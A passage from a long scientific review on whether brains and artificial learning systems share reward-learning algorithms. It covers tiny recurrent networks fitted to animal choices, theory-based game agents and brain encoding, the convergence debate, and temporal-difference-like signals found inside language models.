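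Recurrent networks can also be fitted to choices to identify the strategy behind them. In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) trained very small networks to predict an individual animal's or person's next choice from earlier choices and outcomes. Each unit holds one number that changes from trial to trial, as a stored value does in a classical model. The researchers tested the networks on trials left out of the fitting.

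| Task | Subjects | Network size that predicted best |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal learning | 2 monkeys | 2 units |
| Two-step task | 4 rats | 2 units, statistically level with the best |
| Two-step task with changing transitions | 17 mice | 4 units |
| Three-option reversal learning | 1,010 people | 5 to 20 units |
| Four options with drifting rewards | 918 people | 5 to 20 units |
| Original two-step task | 1,961 people | 5 to 20 units |

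In the animal tasks, the networks outperformed all of the more than 30 classical models, including reinforcement learning and Bayesian ones. In the human tasks, even networks of two to four units outperformed classical models with the same number of changing variables. The gains were consistent but sometimes small. The networks also need more data, because a network of one or two units has 40 to 80 adjustable weights, while a classical model has 2 to 10 parameters. They needed 500 to 3,000 trials per subject to outperform the classical models. People usually complete 150 to 200, so the researchers first trained a large network on everyone's data and then trained small networks to imitate its predictions for each person.

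Small networks are easy to inspect, and these showed patterns that a standard learning rule misses. Suppose a monkey values two pictures at 0.6 and 0.3, chooses the first and gets nothing. The standard rule moves 0.6 towards 0, so after enough failures the monkey should prefer the second picture. In the fitted network, the first picture's value moved towards the second's, so repeated failure led to indifference. In the two-step task, a reward after an unusual transition also left some rats and mice close to indifferent, where a planner would switch and a simple habit learner would stay. Animals that showed this more strongly tended to perform better (correlation 0.62). An animal's learning rate also depended on how strongly it already preferred one option, whereas the standard rule keeps the rate constant.

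Ji-An and colleagues fitted these networks to behaviour rather than training them to earn reward, so the networks describe a strategy but not how an animal acquired it. The researchers also trained a separate agent by meta-reinforcement learning on the two-step task. Its choices changed from trial to trial much like those of a Bayesian model, and unlike those of animals on the same task or of a model-based planner, which is how Wang's group had interpreted its own network.

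### Bayesian inference as a rival

When Ji-An's group simulated learners that followed known rules, the small networks predicted the learners' behavior as well as the true rules did. Networks that can imitate nearly any strategy will also fit the brain's, so a good fit is weak evidence for any particular account of how the brain's strategy arose. The same caution applies to networks trained on a task, since Wang's network learned from reward and the recurrent part of Blanco-Pozo's learned from prediction, yet both tracked the hidden state and produced dopamine-like errors that reflected it.

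There is also a mathematical reason to expect agreement. Training favours the best possible strategy for a whole family of tasks, which is to start with beliefs that match how common each task is and update them by Bayes' rule. The review *Modelling cognitive flexibility with deep neural networks* describes this formal connection, in which training gives the network a "prior", or set of starting beliefs, over tasks. A well-trained network should therefore look Bayesian in both its behaviour and its activity.

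Bayesian models already account for much of the relevant data. *Belief state representation in the dopamine system* reports that in mice with long experience of two reward states, dopamine responses to intermediate rewards did not rise steadily with reward size. A model that computes prediction errors from beliefs about the hidden state reproduced this pattern. *The geometry of context-dependent biased decisions during learning* (Nogueira, Esteki and colleagues, 2026) reports that monkeys inferred from one unexpected outcome that the rewards now favoured the other direction, and immediately changed their choices and reaction times. Both the Bayesian and the prefrontal accounts predict this behaviour.

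The two accounts can both be true, since one describes a calculation and the other explains how a brain might learn it. *Nucleus accumbens dopamine release reflects Bayesian inference during instrumental learning* allows for this, noting that the brain might learn its beliefs implicitly instead of applying Bayes' rule. The accounts conflict only if the Bayesian one includes the claim that inference is exact, or that the animal doesn't learn it through reward.

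For a given belief and outcome, Bayes' rule allows only one new belief. In the agent that Ji-An's group trained, the same preference and outcome led to slightly different changes depending on the earlier history. If animals made the same small errors, that would be much better evidence for a learned network than good performance is. So far, animals in these tasks depart from the Bayesian ideal in ways that the trained agent doesn't. This is a real mismatch, but the agent had practised one task until its strategy settled, while an animal brings habits from everything else it has done.

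To test whether the prefrontal cortex learns from reward, experimenters could disrupt dopamine from the first day of training and record from the cortex. If the 2018 theory is right, the cortex should not develop a signal for the hidden state. If Blanco-Pozo's model is right, the signal should still develop, because the animal can learn to predict what it will observe, but the animal should be slow to act on it.

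## 2023 to 2026: video games again, with theory-building agents and language models

Wang's networks and Hattori's mice became fast learners through long practice on one kind of task. People can often learn to play an unfamiliar video game within minutes, and one explanation is that they work out its rules. Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, built an agent based on this idea. They compared it with 300 people on 90 simple games and reported that it learned about as quickly as they did.

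The agent, EMPA, starts with a language for describing types of object, what happens when two types touch, and how a player wins or loses. It estimates how probable different sets of rules are, revises the estimates after each event using an approximation to Bayes' rule, and chooses moves by simulating them under the most likely rules. In the game *Chase*, the player catches birds, and each caught bird turns into a carcass. If a fleeing bird later touches a carcass, it becomes a predator that kills the player. EMPA can learn that rule from one or two such events. A deep Q-network learns no explicit rules, and it would have to lose this way many times before its value estimates led it to avoid this.

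### Theories in the scanner

In *The neural architecture of theory-based reinforcement learning* (2023), Tomov, Tsividis and colleagues scanned 32 people while they learned games of this kind. Each person played for 54 minutes, across six games of nine levels, with 60 seconds per level whether or not they won. The objects were coloured squares with abstract symbols that gave no hint of what they did. Later levels added new rules, so the players had to keep learning, whereas the games in Cross's study had a few fixed rules.

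The researchers used EMPA to infer the rules a player could have known at each moment, turned those rules into a list of numbers, and tested how well the numbers predicted brain activity. They found evidence that the prefrontal cortex represents the current theory of the game. When the theory changed, they found signs of updating in the prefrontal cortex, the visual cortex and the fusiform gyrus, a fold on the underside of the brain that helps recognise objects. At those moments, information seemed to flow from the prefrontal regions back to the visual ones.

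Tomov and colleagues suggest that the prefrontal cortex sends predictions to visual areas, which compute a "theory prediction error" for each part of the theory. This error differs from the reward prediction error of dopamine neurons. For example, if a square vanishes on contact and the score stays the same, the reward may be exactly as predicted even though the theory is badly wrong. The theory prediction error is closer to the error in predicting observations that trains the recurrent part of Blanco-Pozo's model.

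Tomov's group also found that EMPA's theory predicted activity better than a deep Q-network did, but that comparison has since become harder to rely on. *Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), which reused the recordings and has Tomov as one of its senior authors, reports seven errors in the 2023 code for the deep Q-network. When the agent explored at random, it tried only two of its six actions. When the program reloaded a saved agent, the network that chose the actions kept its random starting weights. The list also includes limiting every reward to the range from −1 to 1, although the designers of the original DQN clipped rewards on purpose.

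In the 2026 analysis, EMPA's theory still predicted activity better than the deep Q-network in 19 of 23 brain regions. But both sets of correlations were around 0.01 or lower, and neither model's predictions passed a corrected significance test outside small clusters in the visual cortex. The differences are too small to be strong evidence that EMPA matches the brain better. The analysis also tested only EMPA's rules, not its planning or exploration.

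### Super Mario and the untrained network

Neither Cross's group nor Tomov's had checked how well an untrained network would do. Researchers working with the Courtois NeuroMod project, which scans a few people for many hours each, ran that check using about 15 hours of scans from each of five people who played *Super Mario Bros.*

In their first comparison, a network trained to classify photographs predicted activity in every brain region better than one trained by reward to play the game. This looks like the opposite of the 2021 result, but the comparison mixed the effects of the goal and the training data. The photograph network had learned from 1.28 million varied images, while the other had seen only *Mario*.

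For a fairer test, they compared small networks of the same design that differed only in their training. Three were trained on frames from the same game. The first learned from reward, which it gained by moving right and scoring and lost by wasting time or dying. The second learned to copy a player's button presses, and the third learned to reproduce the photograph network's features. A fourth network kept its random starting weights.

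On new runs of familiar levels, the reward-trained network did best, followed by the copying network, the one that reproduced features, and the untrained one. The ranking was consistent, but the gaps were less than 1% of the variation in the brain signal, and the original photograph network did no better than the untrained one. The networks' maps of predicted brain regions were almost identical, with an average correlation of 0.97.

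A random network can do this well because it scrambles the image without losing the information in it. *Mario* has few kinds of object, so a particular combination of pixels may be enough to identify a jump, and the regression can learn which brain activity goes with it. On two levels that the researchers had left out, every network's predictions got much worse, and some were worse than predicting the average signal. The reward-trained network did best on these levels, but its predictions were still poor.

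The reward-trained and copying networks predicted brain activity better as their play improved during training. Once they were trained, though, how well a network played a level hardly affected how well it predicted brain activity there, and the level itself made more difference. The two networks succeeded on different levels, yet they predicted brain activity well on nearly the same ones (correlations of 0.88 to 0.99, depending on the person).

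Another project trained networks only to imitate people playing *Shinobi III*, a 1993 action game. A network trained on one person's play predicted that person's brain activity better than a network trained on someone else's. Reward is therefore not the only training goal that produces features useful for predicting brain activity, a question the 2021 comparison with an autoencoder had left open.

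### Language models as players

People come to a new game with a lifetime of knowledge, whereas small networks trained from scratch on one game start with none. Botos and colleagues therefore tested eight large language models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families, the smallest with 9 billion weights. Such models first learn to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. These eight were then trained further, typically by reward on mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers, to write out their reasoning before they answer.

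At each step of a game, a model got a text listing the objects by colour and position, the score, and what the player was carrying. It reasoned in writing and then gave a move, and the whole exchange stayed in its input for the next step. Its weights never changed, so it had to learn each game through changes in its activity, as Wang's frozen networks did.

The researchers compared the models with people, EMPA and a repaired deep Q-network. They had searched 256 settings per game for the deep Q-network. In the table, "distance" is the gap between an agent's times to a first win and the human times, on a logarithmic scale where 0 is a perfect match.

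| Player | Levels solved | Distance from human learning times | Typical steps per repeat win |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 75% | – | 32 |
| EMPA | 64% | 0.49 | 34 |
| Language models | 11% to 65% | 0.28 to 0.65 | 45 to 88 |
| Deep Q-network | 28% | 3.07 | 189 |

The researchers also trained EfficientZero, an agent that learns a model of the game and plans with it. Its distance was 3.22, so planning did not make up for starting from scratch.

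The shares of levels solved by people and language models are not directly comparable, because people moved on after 60 seconds even if they had failed, while a model had to win twice in a row to advance. A model stuck on the fourth level could solve at most three of nine, even if it would have found the later ones easier. A table in the paper's supplement gives much higher rates, such as 87% for DeepSeek V3.2 compared with 65% in the main text, probably because it counts only the levels that an agent reached.

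The learning times include only levels that an agent solved, so Qwen's smallest model, which solved 12 of 108 levels, isn't penalized for failing the other 96. A close match in learning times is therefore impressive for the strongest models but means much less for the weakest.

The models also behaved differently from people after winning. A person who has understood a level usually finds a shorter route the next time. Many of the Qwen models replayed their first winning route move for move, even when their written reasoning had described a shorter one. The larger Qwen models did this less, and DeepSeek's models almost never did.

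### What the match consists of

For the brain analysis, the researchers gave the models text descriptions of games that people had played in the scanner. They recorded each model's internal activity at the last piece of the description, before it wrote anything. From this, they predicted brain activity in 21 of the 32 players with an encoding model, which they fitted to two-thirds of the levels and tested on the rest. They also included button presses, the time, and which game and level was on the screen in the regression, so that they would not attribute to the models what these could explain.

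In visual regions, the best language models reached correlations of about 0.07 to 0.10, while the best reward-trained agent, EfficientZero, stayed below 0.015. The gaps were smaller in the parietal, frontal and motor cortex and in the striatum, but the language models' correlations were roughly ten times higher in every region. Qwen's 35-billion-parameter model predicted brain activity best, ahead of several larger models, though a different model played most like a person.

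Untrained language models with the same architecture did about as well as the reward-trained agents, and the trained versions did 6.4 to 6.9 times better than the untrained ones, so the advantage comes from training rather than size alone. But this control removes both stages of training at once, so it can't separate the effect of reading text from the effect of reward on mathematics and programming.

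In further controls, shuffling the order of a model's activity within a game sharply reduced the correlations, so the match follows events from moment to moment. The predictions were about as good when the prompt gave only the list of possible moves as when it gave general hints or even the true rules of the game. Cutting the models' record of past events to a tenth of its length made the predictions only slightly worse.

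The match does not seem to depend on learning the rules, since it was similar whether or not a model already had them, and it did not drop when most of the history was removed. Botos and colleagues conclude that the match reflects a similar representation of the current state of the game, not similar learning or planning. Their behavioural tests support this reading, because the model activity that predicts brain activity comes from a condition in which the models play badly. With written reasoning turned off, as in the brain analysis, the models solved only 13% to 31% of levels, and DeepSeek V3.2 fell from 65% to 18%.

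The paper's abstract is therefore too strong when it calls the models "compelling computational accounts of human learning and decision making". The evidence about learning comes only from behaviour, and the brain data concern something other than learning.

It is still odd that models that only read text predict activity in the visual cortex better than agents given the board layout directly. The researchers point to the models' broad knowledge of the world and to earlier evidence that language captures much of the structure of human perception. No experiment in the paper tests that explanation.

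### Why the results differ from those of 2021

A deep Q-network predicted activity across the visual, parietal and motor cortex better than rival models in a 2021 study, but it had almost no predictive power in a 2026 study. These findings are compatible because the studies differed in several ways that favoured the network in 2021.

Cross's players spent about 90 minutes on each game, which gave plenty of data, and Cross's group fitted a separate regression to each game. Tomov's players spent nine minutes on each game, and Botos's group appears to have fitted one regression to all six games, with about 36 minutes of play per person. This makes sense for a language model, because the same network reads every game. But the reward-trained agents were separate networks for each game, and a unit that tracks a key in one network may track an enemy in another. A shared regression would therefore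 lower the agents' scores even if each one represented its own game much as people do.

The comparison models also differed between the studies. The *Mario* researchers pointed out that Cross's group had given the regression all four hidden layers of the deep Q-network, but only the last layer of the autoencoder's compressing half. In the *Mario* researchers' own layer-by-layer comparison, the advantage of reward training was small. Cross's group also had no untrained control, which could matter given the *Mario* result, although Haberland's group reported in 2026 that architecture alone was not enough for Atari games.

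An earlier abstract from that group partly supports the 2021 result. Haberland, Ruge and Frimmel (2024), in *Modeling the Human Brain*, scanned 23 people playing *Breakout*, *Space Invaders* and *Enduro*, and found that three kinds of deep Q-network predicted both movements and brain activity better than chance. The most advanced, which has a memory, predicted movements best. Its first layer best predicted early visual cortex and its last layer best predicted motor areas, a gradient that Cross's group had not clearly seen. But Haberland's group compared deep Q-networks only with one another, so the abstract can't show that training by reward explains these predictions.

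### What a correlation of 0.1 supports

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for. A correlation of 0.10 corresponds to 1% of the variation in the brain signal, and 0.015 to about 0.02%. Both are small, but brain scans are noisy, so even a perfect model would predict only part of the signal.

Researchers usually estimate how much noise limits a model's correlation with brain recordings by showing people the same thing twice and checking how well the two recordings agree. That was impossible here because the players made different moves. On the first level of the puzzle game *Bait*, 14 of 21 players had already made a unique sequence of moves by the fifth step. The best language models reach a correlation of about 0.1, which is half the maximum if noise limits every model to 0.2, but only a fifth if the limit is 0.5. Botos and colleagues note that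 language models reach similar correlations in some of the same regions when people listen to stories, so the values are normal for this kind of work.

The noise is the same for every model tested on a region, so comparisons between models are sound, apart from the problem of fitting six games at once. Comparisons between regions are unsound, since the visual cortex may stand out only because its signal is cleaner. Correlations of this size leave about 99% of the signal unexplained. Some of that is noise, and some may reflect the learning and planning that the researchers hoped to capture.

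The 2026 study tested the striatum, which the 2021 study had not, and found that language models predicted its activity better than agents trained by reward on the same games did. This is weak evidence against the idea that the striatum learns by reward prediction error, because the researchers used the agents' internal activity as predictors, not their prediction errors.

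## Did brains and algorithms reach the same solution, or did researchers look for one?

Researchers have reported resemblances between brains and reward-learning algorithms at several levels, from the firing of single dopamine neurons to the features a game-playing network extracts from the screen. One explanation is convergence. Learning from delayed reward is hard, and if the problem has only a few good solutions, evolution and engineering should arrive at the same ones, just as birds and bats both evolved wings.

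The other explanation is that researchers produced or selected the resemblance. Many of them knew both psychology and computer science, so they could build algorithms on ideas from animal learning, or take an existing algorithm and search brain recordings for signs of it. If they did, the less strict their search was, the less informative a match is.

### Few solutions to hard problems

In 2024, the philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins argued for convergence. Their contravariance principle holds that the harder a network's task is, the fewer ways there are to do it, and so the more alike any two successful networks are likely to be. A network that only has to tell day from night could use brightness, colour or the length of shadows, but one that has to recognise a thousand kinds of object in any light has far fewer options.

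Cao and Yamins argued this informally, and Yamins and Nayebi (2026) formalized part of the argument in *Contravariance Theory*. Two layered networks that do the same task are weakly aligned at a layer if a linear map (weighted sums plus constants) converts one network's activity there into the other's. They are strongly aligned if their units can be matched one to one, with matched units behaving the same apart from scale.

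The first theorem concerns networks that are weakly aligned at two neighbouring layers. Let d be the number of units in the earlier layer, and m the smallest number of them that a network of this design must use to do the task well. A harder task has a larger m. Then:

share of units with an exact partner ≥ m/d

If the layer has 512 units and the task needs at least 384, at least 75% of the units must have exact partners in the other network, because each unit's response has a bend. A common type of unit, for example, outputs zero until its input passes a threshold, and its output rises steadily after that. A linear map can't remove or move these bends, so they must coincide in the two networks.

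According to the second theorem, if two networks without redundant units are aligned at their last layer, they must also be aligned at earlier layers, except in cases so rare that randomly chosen weights would never produce them. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergence between networks and brains is "probably inevitable" when the task is hard enough.

Nobody has checked whether a brain meets the conditions for this, which are that its networks have no redundancy and that learning avoids the rare exceptions. Yamins and Nayebi leave both questions to future work, though they speculate that evolution favours lean networks because they save energy. Their main proofs also assume simple artificial units arranged in layers.

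These theorems concern what a trained network represents, not how it learned. They might explain why a game-playing network's features predict activity in the visual and parietal cortex, but they don't imply that dopamine neurons should signal reward prediction errors. It's less clear that there are only a few good learning rules. The Chinese company DeepSeek trains language models to reason with GRPO, a method that generates several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. GRPO never learns a value for the intermediate steps. This works because an engineer can ask the same question many times, whereas an animal lives through each situation once. The argument that brains and algorithms converged on temporal-difference learning therefore depends on both facing the same limits, as well as on the difficulty of the problem.

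Even representations may match simply because brains and networks process similar images, do similar tasks and share design features such as convolution, which is the null hypothesis set out in *The Information-Theoretic Imperative* (2025). Some of the shared design was deliberate. In 1980, Kunihiko Fukushima modelled an early convolutional network on cells in the visual cortex. The *Super Mario* researchers came close to testing this hypothesis by comparing networks that differed only in their training. The training goal made little difference, so input and architecture accounted for most of the match.

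The contravariance principle also poses a problem for dopamine research, because most dopamine experiments use easy tasks, which many different models can fit. When a mouse smells an odour and waits for water, for example, distributional learning, normalized rewards and an efficient code can all reproduce much of what its dopamine neurons do. For this reason, Yamins and Nayebi advise neuroscientists to use complex, natural tasks. They cite work by Ann Huang and colleagues, who found that recurrent networks trained on harder tasks developed more similar activity, even as their weights became more different.

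### Where each match came from

The matches differ in how much the algorithm owed to research on brains and behaviour, and in how researchers came to compare the two.

| Match | Origin of the algorithm | How researchers made the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction errors in dopamine neurons | Partly theories of animal conditioning, partly engineering | Theorists explained recordings they had already seen, then made new predictions |
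| A network that learns to learn, as a model of the prefrontal cortex | Machine learning | Wang and colleagues simulated six findings chosen to illustrate their theory |
| Gates that control what the prefrontal cortex stores | Machine learning | Neuroscientists took the idea from LSTM networks |
| Optimistic and pessimistic dopamine neurons | Machine learning, to improve scores | Dabney's group looked for the pattern in existing recordings |
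| Features of a game-playing network | Training by reward, in an architecture partly modelled on the visual cortex | Cross's group fitted a regression to each voxel |

The gates are the clearest case of borrowing, because LSTM networks inspired the theory of striatal gating. Wang and colleagues note that more recent versions of the theory have counterparts to all three LSTM gates, which take in, keep and release information.

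Temporal-difference learning has roots in both conditioning experiments and engineering. The engineering roots are evidence of some convergence between brains and algorithms, but the evidence would be stronger if the version that neuroscientists compared with dopamine had come from engineering alone.

Distributional learning has the most independent origin, since its designers wanted better agents and were not working from dopamine recordings. In neuroscience, John Mikhael and Rafal Bogacz proposed in 2016, a year before C51, that D1 and D2 cells in the striatum together store both the average and the spread of rewards. Researchers in the two fields had separately concluded that a reward learner might need to track more than the average.

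If an algorithm was developed independently of brain research, its designers didn't build in the resemblance. Researchers could still have tried many such algorithms on the same recordings and published the one that fitted.

### The cost of an uncounted search

Suppose neuroscientists compare ten algorithms with brain recordings, and the brain uses none of them. If each has a 10% chance of matching by accident, the chance of at least one match is:

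1 − (1 − 0.1)¹⁰ = 1 − 0.35 = 0.65

A reader who sees only the successful paper would put the risk of an accidental match at 10%, when the chance of at least one such match in ten tries was 65%. This can happen without dishonesty, for example if ten laboratories each try one algorithm and the nine that find nothing don't publish.

Suppose instead that the brain does use two of the ten algorithms, and that a study detects a real match 80% of the time. The search then produces 1.6 real matches on average and 0.8 accidental ones, so a third of the published matches are wrong.

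In 2017, Matteo Hessel and colleagues built a DeepMind agent called Rainbow by adding six improvements to the deep Q-network. These improvements are a realistic list of candidates to look for in the brain. The table gives the closest well-known search for each one.

| Component | What it does | Nearest search in the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Distributional learning | Predicts the whole spread of future rewards | The mouse analysis of 2020 |
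| Prioritised replay | Relearns more often from surprising experiences | Marcelo Mattar and Nathaniel Daw (2018) used a related rule to explain the order in which the hippocampus, a structure important for memory, replays past events |
| Multi-step learning | Updates a prediction from several later rewards at once | Long-standing work on eligibility traces, fading records of recent events that let a reward change earlier predictions |
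| Dueling networks | Separate the value of a situation from the advantage of each action | Cross's group looked for a similar advantage signal, though not to test this design |
| Double Q-learning | Uses separate estimates to choose the next action and to judge it, which reduces overestimation | None well known |
| Noisy networks | Add learned random noise to the weights so that the agent explores | None well known |

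If the brain used none of the six, researchers would have had a 47% chance of at least one accidental match by testing them all, and a 10% chance by testing only distributional learning. The true figure is unknown because no register records the comparisons researchers tried and abandoned.

Hessel's results suggest a better test of convergence. His group removed one component of the agent at a time. The median score fell most without prioritised replay or multi-step learning, and next most without distributional learning. Removing double Q-learning or the dueling design made little difference. If evolution and engineering favour the same solutions, the brain should be more likely to use the components that contributed most to the agent's score.

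The three most valuable components have the best-known counterparts in the brain. Brains and algorithms may have reached the same solutions, but neuroscientists are also more likely to hear about a component that works well and look for it. To separate the two explanations, they would have to test all six components to the same standard and publish the failures.

### Grid cells and the designers' choices

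A dispute about navigation shows how researchers can unintentionally build a resemblance to the brain into a network. Grid cells are neurons in the entorhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus, that fire when an animal is at any of the places that together form a regular triangular pattern across the floor. In 2018, several groups, including one at DeepMind, reported that networks trained to keep track of their position from their own movements developed units with similar patterns. Nobody had instructed the networks to form grids, so the networks and the brain seemed to have converged on a good solution to navigation.

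Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete (2022) trained thousands of such networks with different settings. Nearly all learned to track position, but few developed grid cells. Whether they did depended on details that had little to do with navigation, especially the output the researchers trained them to produce, which was the activity of simulated place cells that each fire around one location. Grids appeared mainly when the researchers surrounded each cell's firing zone with a ring of inhibition and chose its width carefully. Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that the designers' choices, not the task of tracking position, had produced the grids.

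Ben Sorscher and colleagues, including Yamins and Nayebi, replied later that year that a published mathematical theory already specified which settings would produce grids. They argued that Schaeffer's group had mostly tested settings where the theory predicted none. Schaeffer's group answered in 2023 that the theory was only a rough guide and that the reply had in effect confirmed their point.

The reply shows that grids don't appear at random, but it doesn't restore the original inference, because a network can evidently track its position well without grid cells. It is still unclear whether the extra conditions hold in a real brain or whether modellers adopted them because they produced grids. Yamins and Nayebi still count navigation among the successes of task-trained networks and cite a 2021 study of the entorhinal cortex.

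The comparisons with reward circuits involved similar choices. In the simulation of Harlow's monkeys, the learning curve left out the networks that didn't reach top performance. Selecting for good performance is less worrying than selecting for resemblance to monkeys, but it hid the fact that the same design and training led to different results. For the mouse neurons, Dabney's group chose a version of distributional learning that suited the recorded responses instead of the one used in its best agents.

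### Why dopamine is a stronger case

An accidental match is much less likely when a theory makes several predictions. Suppose an algorithm has to match the recordings in three ways, each with a 10% chance of happening by accident. If the three are independent, all of them would happen 0.1% of the time, and a search through ten algorithms would find such a match about 1% of the time. In practice, the predictions of one theory aren't independent. If the first accidental match raises the chance of each of the others to 50%, all three happen 2.5% of the time, and the search finds an accidental match 22% of the time. If the algorithm also has to pass a test on new data that an accidental match would pass 10% of the time, that 22% falls to about 2.5%.

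The prediction-error account of dopamine is at least as well supported as this last case. A single equation accounted for several features of the monkey recordings, and the theory then passed tests on data collected after it was proposed, including the blocking experiment with artificial dopamine bursts. Chance and selective searching can't plausibly explain so much agreement.

For distributional learning, the original evidence was thinner. The spread of reversal points, their link to asymmetry and the decoded reward distribution came largely from the same 40 neurons, so they count for less than three separate tests would. New recordings have since added evidence. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning in the Mammalian Brain*, an early account of the striatum experiment by Lowet, Zheng and colleagues, reported "a remarkable degree of convergence" between the algorithm and the brain. They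 meant a resemblance, since they had designed the odours to reveal the algorithm's signature. But the experiment could have failed to show one, because a striatum that stored only averages would not have distinguished fixed from variable rewards.

Linked predictions make an accidental match less likely, but they don't rule out a rival theory that makes the same predictions. Schütt's efficient code, for example, also explains the link between asymmetry and reversal point. So the diversity of dopamine neurons is unlikely to be an artifact of the search, but it's less certain that the distributional algorithm is the right explanation.

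### Prediction errors inside language models

If capable learners tend to discover temporal-difference learning, it should also appear in systems that nobody designed to use it. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, looked for it in Meta's language model Llama 3 70B. They describe the model as trained only to predict the next token, a short piece of text.

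The researchers searched the model's internal activity with sparse autoencoders, small networks that re-describe activity as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. This is useful because a single number in a language model's activity often helps represent several unrelated things.

In the first task, the model made two choices in a row to earn a reward, based on a written record of its earlier attempts. It completed 100 runs of 30 rounds each, and its choices in the first seven rounds were random so that it would see the alternatives. The model often found the best sequence, while a version with 8 billion weights did no better than chance. Q-learning fitted the model's choices better than a learner that considers only immediate rewards. About halfway through the model's 80 blocks of layers, one feature correlated at 0.58 with the temporal-difference error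 from Q-learning. When Demircan and colleagues set this feature to zero, the model earned less and its choices looked less like Q-learning.

The feature was the best match among many, so the problem of uncounted searches applies here too. Suppose an autoencoder has 10,000 features, none related to prediction errors. With 100 independent observations, the best of them would still reach a correlation of about 0.4 by chance, and with 1,000 observations about 0.12. The group trained each autoencoder on 18,000 samples of activity in this task, but the task has so few situations that far fewer of the samples are independent.

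The intervention is better evidence than the correlation, because a feature that matched by luck shouldn't affect the model's choices. But the control is weaker than it looks, because it removed the feature that correlated least with the error, and that feature might have mattered little for any purpose. A stricter control would remove features that are just as active but unrelated to reward.

Two further tasks differ in how much they can show about convergence:

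- **Predicting another agent.** The model read the moves and rewards of Q-learning agents crossing a 5-by-5 grid and predicted their next moves. Features correlated at 0.75 or more with the agents' errors. But a system that has to predict a Q-learner benefits from imitating its calculations, so the researchers had in effect put the algorithm into the text.
- **Learning without reward.** The model read a random walk among 15 named items arranged in three clusters, and predicted the next item. Its features resembled predictions of which items would come up over many future steps (0.62) more than a table of what directly follows what (0.49). Removing the feature that best matched the associated error lowered its accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%. The best possible accuracy was about 25%, because each item could lead to about four others.

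The random walk is the most interesting case for convergence because no reward or Q-learner was involved, and predicting the next item doesn't require looking many steps ahead. Temporal-difference learning can also build predictions about events other than reward, and Demircan and colleagues suggest that such long-range predictions help a model build a general picture of its task.

Still, a language model is a poor example of an independent learner. Its training text includes textbooks on reinforcement learning, Q-learning programs and many accounts of learning from disappointment, written by people who have dopamine neurons. The model may have developed the calculation because it is useful, or picked it up from text that describes or reflects it, and these experiments can't distinguish the two. The error also changes only the model's activity while it reads, with its weights frozen. If this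 resembles anything in the brain, it is the fast learning that Wang's theory places in the prefrontal cortex, not the slow changes that dopamine makes to connections.

Models trained without human text would provide cleaner evidence. Jiuqi Wang and colleagues (2024) showed that simple transformers, the type of network behind language models, can carry out temporal-difference learning in their activity, and that they do so after training on many small prediction problems. But the researchers trained the networks with a temporal-difference algorithm, so the training itself introduced the rule.

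In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) report "value neurons" and "dopamine neurons", which they named by analogy with the brain. They stopped a model after each paragraph of a solution to a maths problem, had it finish the solution several times from there, and used the share of correct endings as the value at that point. Leaving discounting aside, if the share rises from 0.3 to 0.8 after a paragraph, the prediction error is +0.5. They then trained a small network, called a probe, to predict these errors from the model's activity, and found that fewer than 1% of the numbers in one layer were enough.

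The probe was trained to find information about progress, so its success shows that the information is present, but not that the model calculates an error or uses one. The main models in this part of the study had also been tuned by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which makes them even less independent than Llama.

The interventions concerned the value neurons. Setting the top 1% to zero in one of four layers cut one model's accuracy on maths problems from 75.2% to 20.3% on average, while removing random neurons left it at 74.6%. Factual recall hardly changed in the one layer where it was tested. Xu and colleagues call these results preliminary, partly because the chosen neurons may have unusually large activity, and removing such neurons could do damage whatever they represent.

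Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, found something closer to a value than an error in the language model Qwen3-8B. They used 300 invented conversations in which the model had to guess a hidden rule, such as including a dash, from replies of +1 or −1. They averaged the difference between the model's activity just before and just after it satisfied the rule, which gave them a direction in its activity. On maths problems, activity along this direction was higher when the model judged its answer correct, and it dropped sharply just before the model wrote a phrase such as "Wait" and changed course. The model corrected itself less often when they increased activity along this direction, and more often when they decreased it.

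A negative prediction error would signal a sudden drop in value, but Jiang and colleagues don't report a separate signal for the drop itself. Any system that works through long problems would benefit from an estimate of whether it is on the right track, so finding such an estimate is weaker evidence of a shared learning rule than finding a prediction error signal would be.

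## Can the same learning system value different things?

Even if brains and artificial agents learn from reward in the same way, and researchers found the match without an extensive search, they could still pursue different things. The clearest test is to compare two agents with identical learning rules and opposite reward functions.

### Two agents with opposite rewards

Both agents use distributional learning, with three channels that place 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 of their weight on positive errors. The first agent's reward is +1 for food and −1 for a shock, and the second agent's rewards are the opposite. A red light leads to food three times out of four and to a shock otherwise, and a blue light does the reverse.

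In the first agent's channel with a share of 0.8, the upward and downward pushes on V, the prediction for the red light, cancel when 0.8 × 0.75 × (1 − V) = 0.2 × 0.25 × (1 + V), which gives V ≈ 0.85.

| Share of positive weight | Prediction (reversal point) | Error after the +1 outcome | Error after the −1 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.14 | +1.14 | −0.86 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | +0.50 | −1.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.85 | +0.15 | −1.85 |

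The table describes the first agent after the red light and the second agent after the blue light equally well. Someone who had only these numbers could recover each channel's asymmetry and reversal point. They could even use the decoding method of the 2020 mouse study to find that the reward is 1 three times out of four and −1 otherwise. The results would be the same for both agents, because the learning rule receives only the reward as a number, not the event that produced it.

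We could tell the two agents apart only with a record of which events came with which errors. Dabney's group had such a record for the mice.

In nature, an animal that sought out shocks would soon die, so evolution rules out many reward functions. The learning rule would work just as well without this limit, which comes from what a particular body needs to survive.

### One circuit, many wants

Researchers have found signals that resemble reward prediction errors in mice, rats, macaques and people, but these species want different things. For example, the scent of a female mouse attracts male mice but not macaques. If these species share a learning rule, that rule can't explain the differences in what they want.

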